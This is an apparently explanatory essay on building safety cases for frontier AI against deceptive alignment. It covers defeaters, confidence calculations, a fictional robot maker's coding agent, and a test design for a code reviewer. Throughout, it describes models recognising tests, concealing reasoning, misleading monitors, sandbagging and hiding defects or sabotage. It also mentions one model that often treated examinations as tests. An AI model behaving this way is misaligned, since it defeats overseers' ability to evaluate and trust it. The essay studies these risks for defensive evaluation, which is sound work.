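| Training made the model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers | An increase of X% in faithfulness | It could reason openly in tests and conceal its reasoning elsewhere |
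| Developers better understand the model's awareness of its situation | A study of the model's internal activity finds such awareness in under X% of examples | It probably has little control over this activity, but the tools may miss some of the awareness |
| Oversight by another model limits deception | Anti-scheming training reduces the risk of deceptive alignment by X% | It could behave well whenever it recognised a test |
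| Monitoring after deployment detects unfaithful reasoning | A monitor achieves X% accuracy, judged against human reviewers | It could write reasoning that misleads both the monitor and the people |

Studying internal activity depends least on the model's cooperation, but a strict limit would rule out a model such as Mythos 5.2, which often treated its situation as a test when Anthropic examined its internal activity. The evidence for oversight by another model comes from anti-scheming training, which changes the model itself, so even an excellent result would not show that such oversight works.

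Some of the evidence in the weapons branch is more trustworthy because, unlike answers to test questions, it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Examples are a record of the documents that a company removed from its training data and proof that only identified organisations can retrain the model. The most trustworthy evidence therefore tends to concern what people did to the model or allowed it to access. This is a good reason to collect evidence throughout development, as the York researchers want. But such records establish only that the company took a precaution, and somebody still has to find out whether it worked.

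### What alignment researchers could reply

A developer can remove documents about nerve agents because it knows roughly which ones teach a model about them, but nobody has a comparable list of documents that teach a model to deceive. Alignment researchers could therefore reply that they concentrate on finished models because they don't yet know which development decisions would prevent deception. Researchers at AISI list how much current training encourages deception as an open question. Aircraft designers, by contrast, have long experience of which design choices make an aircraft safer.

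They could also reply that traditional safety cases are a poor model for an adversary. An aircraft is complicated, but engineers understand its parts, and no part is trying to pass inspection. Balesni and colleagues built their sketch around an AI that might be trying to. The York diagram has no step for checking how the model might have influenced the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also emphasise that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and they criticise a proposal for a "national security safety case" for mixing them. Deceptive alignment requires some mixing, because it is a hazard that can behave like an attacker.

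The two approaches are compatible, though, and Feakins and colleagues accept that alignment researchers' tests could be an important part of a safety evaluation. A developer could adopt the York list of hazards and controls and also ask whether a scheming model could have produced each piece of evidence. The waterworks would then read its archive before training and still distrust a perfect score afterwards.

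### Greenblatt's objection

Even a safety case that covered all of this might mislead the people who wrote it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, warns of "bad epistemic effects" on researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe, because they will tend to look for reasons to believe it. The problem is worse if the company would very likely go ahead without a good safety case, because the document then mainly makes the company look responsible.

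Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish *risk reports*, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and risks that the company cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review it and check what the company had removed before publication. The report would not have to conclude how high the risk is.

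The main argument against this is that it could shift the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a company that has to argue for safety will fail, which suggests that it should stop. A report that only collects evidence might contain no compelling sign of danger, which suggests that the company can continue. This difference matters especially for deceptive alignment, because evidence would also be lacking if a system were deceiving people successfully. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that a bad safety case would alarm anyone enough to stop them. Greenblatt would still let a company include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

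Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint is an old one. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided, and Feakins and colleagues trace it to a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. In their view, a proper safety case avoids this because engineers gather evidence about risks from the beginning, when they can still change the design.

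This answers only part of the objection. Starting earlier gives engineers more chances to find problems, but the company still writes the document and wants to release its model. Paper safety was also a problem in industries that had used safety cases for decades, so experience with the method does not eliminate it.

Having someone else argue the opposite side deals with the bias more directly. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that each spent about a day a week on it for three months. This is a modest amount of work for a large company, although three months is a long time when new models appear so often.

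### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby include this kind of opposition in the safety case itself. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a systematic search for *defeaters*, which are stated reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Developers first build a positive argument from claims and evidence, then look for defeaters, try to answer them and record how they did so. Finally, they decide whether they can accept any remaining doubts.

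*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. Suppose the waterworks claims that its reviewer reports every defect it finds, and cites a perfect score on planted flaws.

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim. An engineer might find a real program that the reviewer passed even though its written reasoning mentions the flaw.
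- An *undermining* defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. The planted flaws might have appeared in the reviewer's training data, so that it only had to remember them.
- An *undercutting* defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The score may be accurate and the flaws new, but the reviewer recognised the test.

An undercutting defeater can hold even when the score is accurate, so a higher score or a longer test doesn't answer it. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to write down the assumption behind each step as a *side-claim*, so that such defeaters are easier to spot. In one of Barrett and colleagues' examples, a company has successfully rehearsed an emergency shutdown of its AI. The rehearsal supports a claim about real emergencies only if it was realistic, and a critic might object that staff under pressure would not follow the procedure.

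Developers also have to ask how much each piece of evidence adds. One measure subtracts the probability of a claim C before the evidence E from its probability afterwards:

weight of evidence = P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose the waterworks is 90 per cent confident that its reviewer is honest. An honest reviewer would certainly pass the test, and a dishonest one would have a 96 per cent chance of recognising the test and passing. After a pass, the company's confidence should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.96), or about 90.4 per cent.

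### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves. They used part of an existing safety case for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues later criticised that safety case for linking the claim directly to evidence, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues had already added intermediate steps and some defeaters.

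Their fragment had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. A complete safety case would be much longer, and with 70 independent components at 99.3 per cent, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 61 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such high confidence in claims about the future. They report that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the numbers only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Trying to estimate the numbers can still improve a safety case, because it makes people explain what they are unsure about.

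A developer could also support one claim with several different arguments, so that the claim still has support if one fails. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each argument's chance of being wrong comes from the possibility that the model recognises its tests, both are wrong at least 5 per cent of the time. Adding arguments helps much more if at least one does not rely on the model's behaviour in tests.

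Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities, partly because others could repeat the exercise. The panel would have to exclude the model under assessment and any models closely related to it.

A simpler method, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is to count the doubts, or defeaters, that have been resolved. Engineers who have resolved three of four write 3|4. The count is easy to check, but every defeater counts equally. If the unresolved doubt is whether the model recognised its tests, it may matter more than the other three together.

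### A robot maker's coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* applies Assurance 2.0 to RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. The top claim in RobotCorp's safety case is that a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million.

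The case divides this allowance among *risk pathways*, the routes by which harm could occur. Harm that involves human malice gets 1 in 20,000, and all other harm gets the same. RobotCorp then splits the allowance for other harm equally between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. A scheming agent could hurt people through the code it writes for the robots, or it could act directly on the company's systems, such as its finances.

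Three arguments support the claim about scheming through robot code:

- **Inability:** The agent cannot scheme well enough to sabotage the code. RobotCorp takes this argument from DeepMind.
- **Physical protection:** The robots have hardware limits that no software can override.
- **Code oversight:** Automated checks and two human reviewers catch harmful code before it becomes part of the product.

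DeepMind had made its inability argument without first listing the ways severe harm could arise. Barrett and colleagues found this surprising because engineers normally list hazards first. Breaking the harm down by pathway makes RobotCorp consider what would happen if the agent could scheme after all. A robot that physically cannot move fast enough to injure anyone is safe whether the agent makes a mistake or attempts sabotage.

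One defeater that Barrett and colleagues list is that the model might recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour. They rate this as serious for the inability argument but inapplicable to the physical protections and code oversight, because oversight examines the code the agent actually writes. This is too optimistic. RobotCorp would measure its oversight by planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks catch. The company assumes an opponent who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes. If the agent is considerably better than that and hid its skill in tests, the planted attacks will be too easy to catch. Barrett and colleagues recognise this problem but assign it to the inability argument, which they plan to remove, and nobody would then be responsible for it.

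The numbers are also unfinished. Robot code alone uses up the full 1 in 40,000 allotted to scheming, which leaves nothing for direct attacks on the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the 1 in 10,000 target, and the evidence for code oversight does not exist yet. They therefore have RobotCorp decide whether to pay for more safety work instead of whether to use the agent.

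The safety case is most useful on evidence that the agent helps to produce. A coding agent writes tests, comments and descriptions of its changes, all of which could influence the people checking its work. Under RobotCorp's rules, none of this counts as evidence unless a person or tool independently confirms it, and a register records who or what did so. A tool that the agent helped to build does not count as independent. Human reviewers examine each change before they see the agent's explanation of it.

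The York diagram would be stronger with a similar rule. RobotCorp also bars the agent from working on the safety case, but so far only by policy. Barrett and colleagues note that a breach might go undetected.

### An argument fragment for the code reviewer

The waterworks could write a small part of its own safety case in the same form.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before a release, the reviewer reports every defect it finds that could overfill the tank |
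| Evidence | It reported all 200 planted flaws of this kind in practice programs |
| Side-claim | It treats practice programs in the same way as real ones |
| Defeater | The reviewer recognised the test |
| Further evidence | It also reports defects in real programs that an engineer has already found and kept secret |

To collect the further evidence, an engineer searches each new program for defects and lists them on paper before the reviewer receives it. The reviewer then gets the program unchanged, with the real deadline. The program contains no artificial flaw or invented company for the reviewer to recognise, and the deadline gives a dishonest reviewer its usual reason to conceal defects. The program does not run on the pumps until the engineer has compared the reviewer's list of defects with the one on paper.

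A reviewer that leaves out a defect may have missed it or concealed it. To find out which, the engineer can give copies of the reviewer the same program several times with a close release date and several times with a distant one. If the copies regularly omit the defect only when the date is close, the waterworks has good evidence of concealment. If they never report it, they probably can't find it, and the waterworks needs a better reviewer for that type of code.

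If the reviewer reports all of the first 50 defects on the engineer's lists, and the cases are independent, the waterworks can be 99 per cent confident that the reviewer leaves out fewer than about 9 per cent of such defects. This is weaker than the original claim that the reviewer reports every defect, so the waterworks should revise that claim. At 20 such defects a year, even the weaker claim would take two and a half years to support, and the waterworks might have to start again if the model is updated.

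The new evidence is still more useful than another 200 planted flaws would be. If a dishonest reviewer had a one in five chance of reporting all 50 defects, the company's confidence that its reviewer is honest would rise from 90.4 to about 97.9 per cent.

One defeater would remain, because the engineer can list only defects that a person can find, and a very capable reviewer might conceal only subtler ones. Comparing the review with the engineer's list would not reveal this, so the waterworks would have to record it as a residual doubt, which it could reasonably accept if the tank had a float switch.
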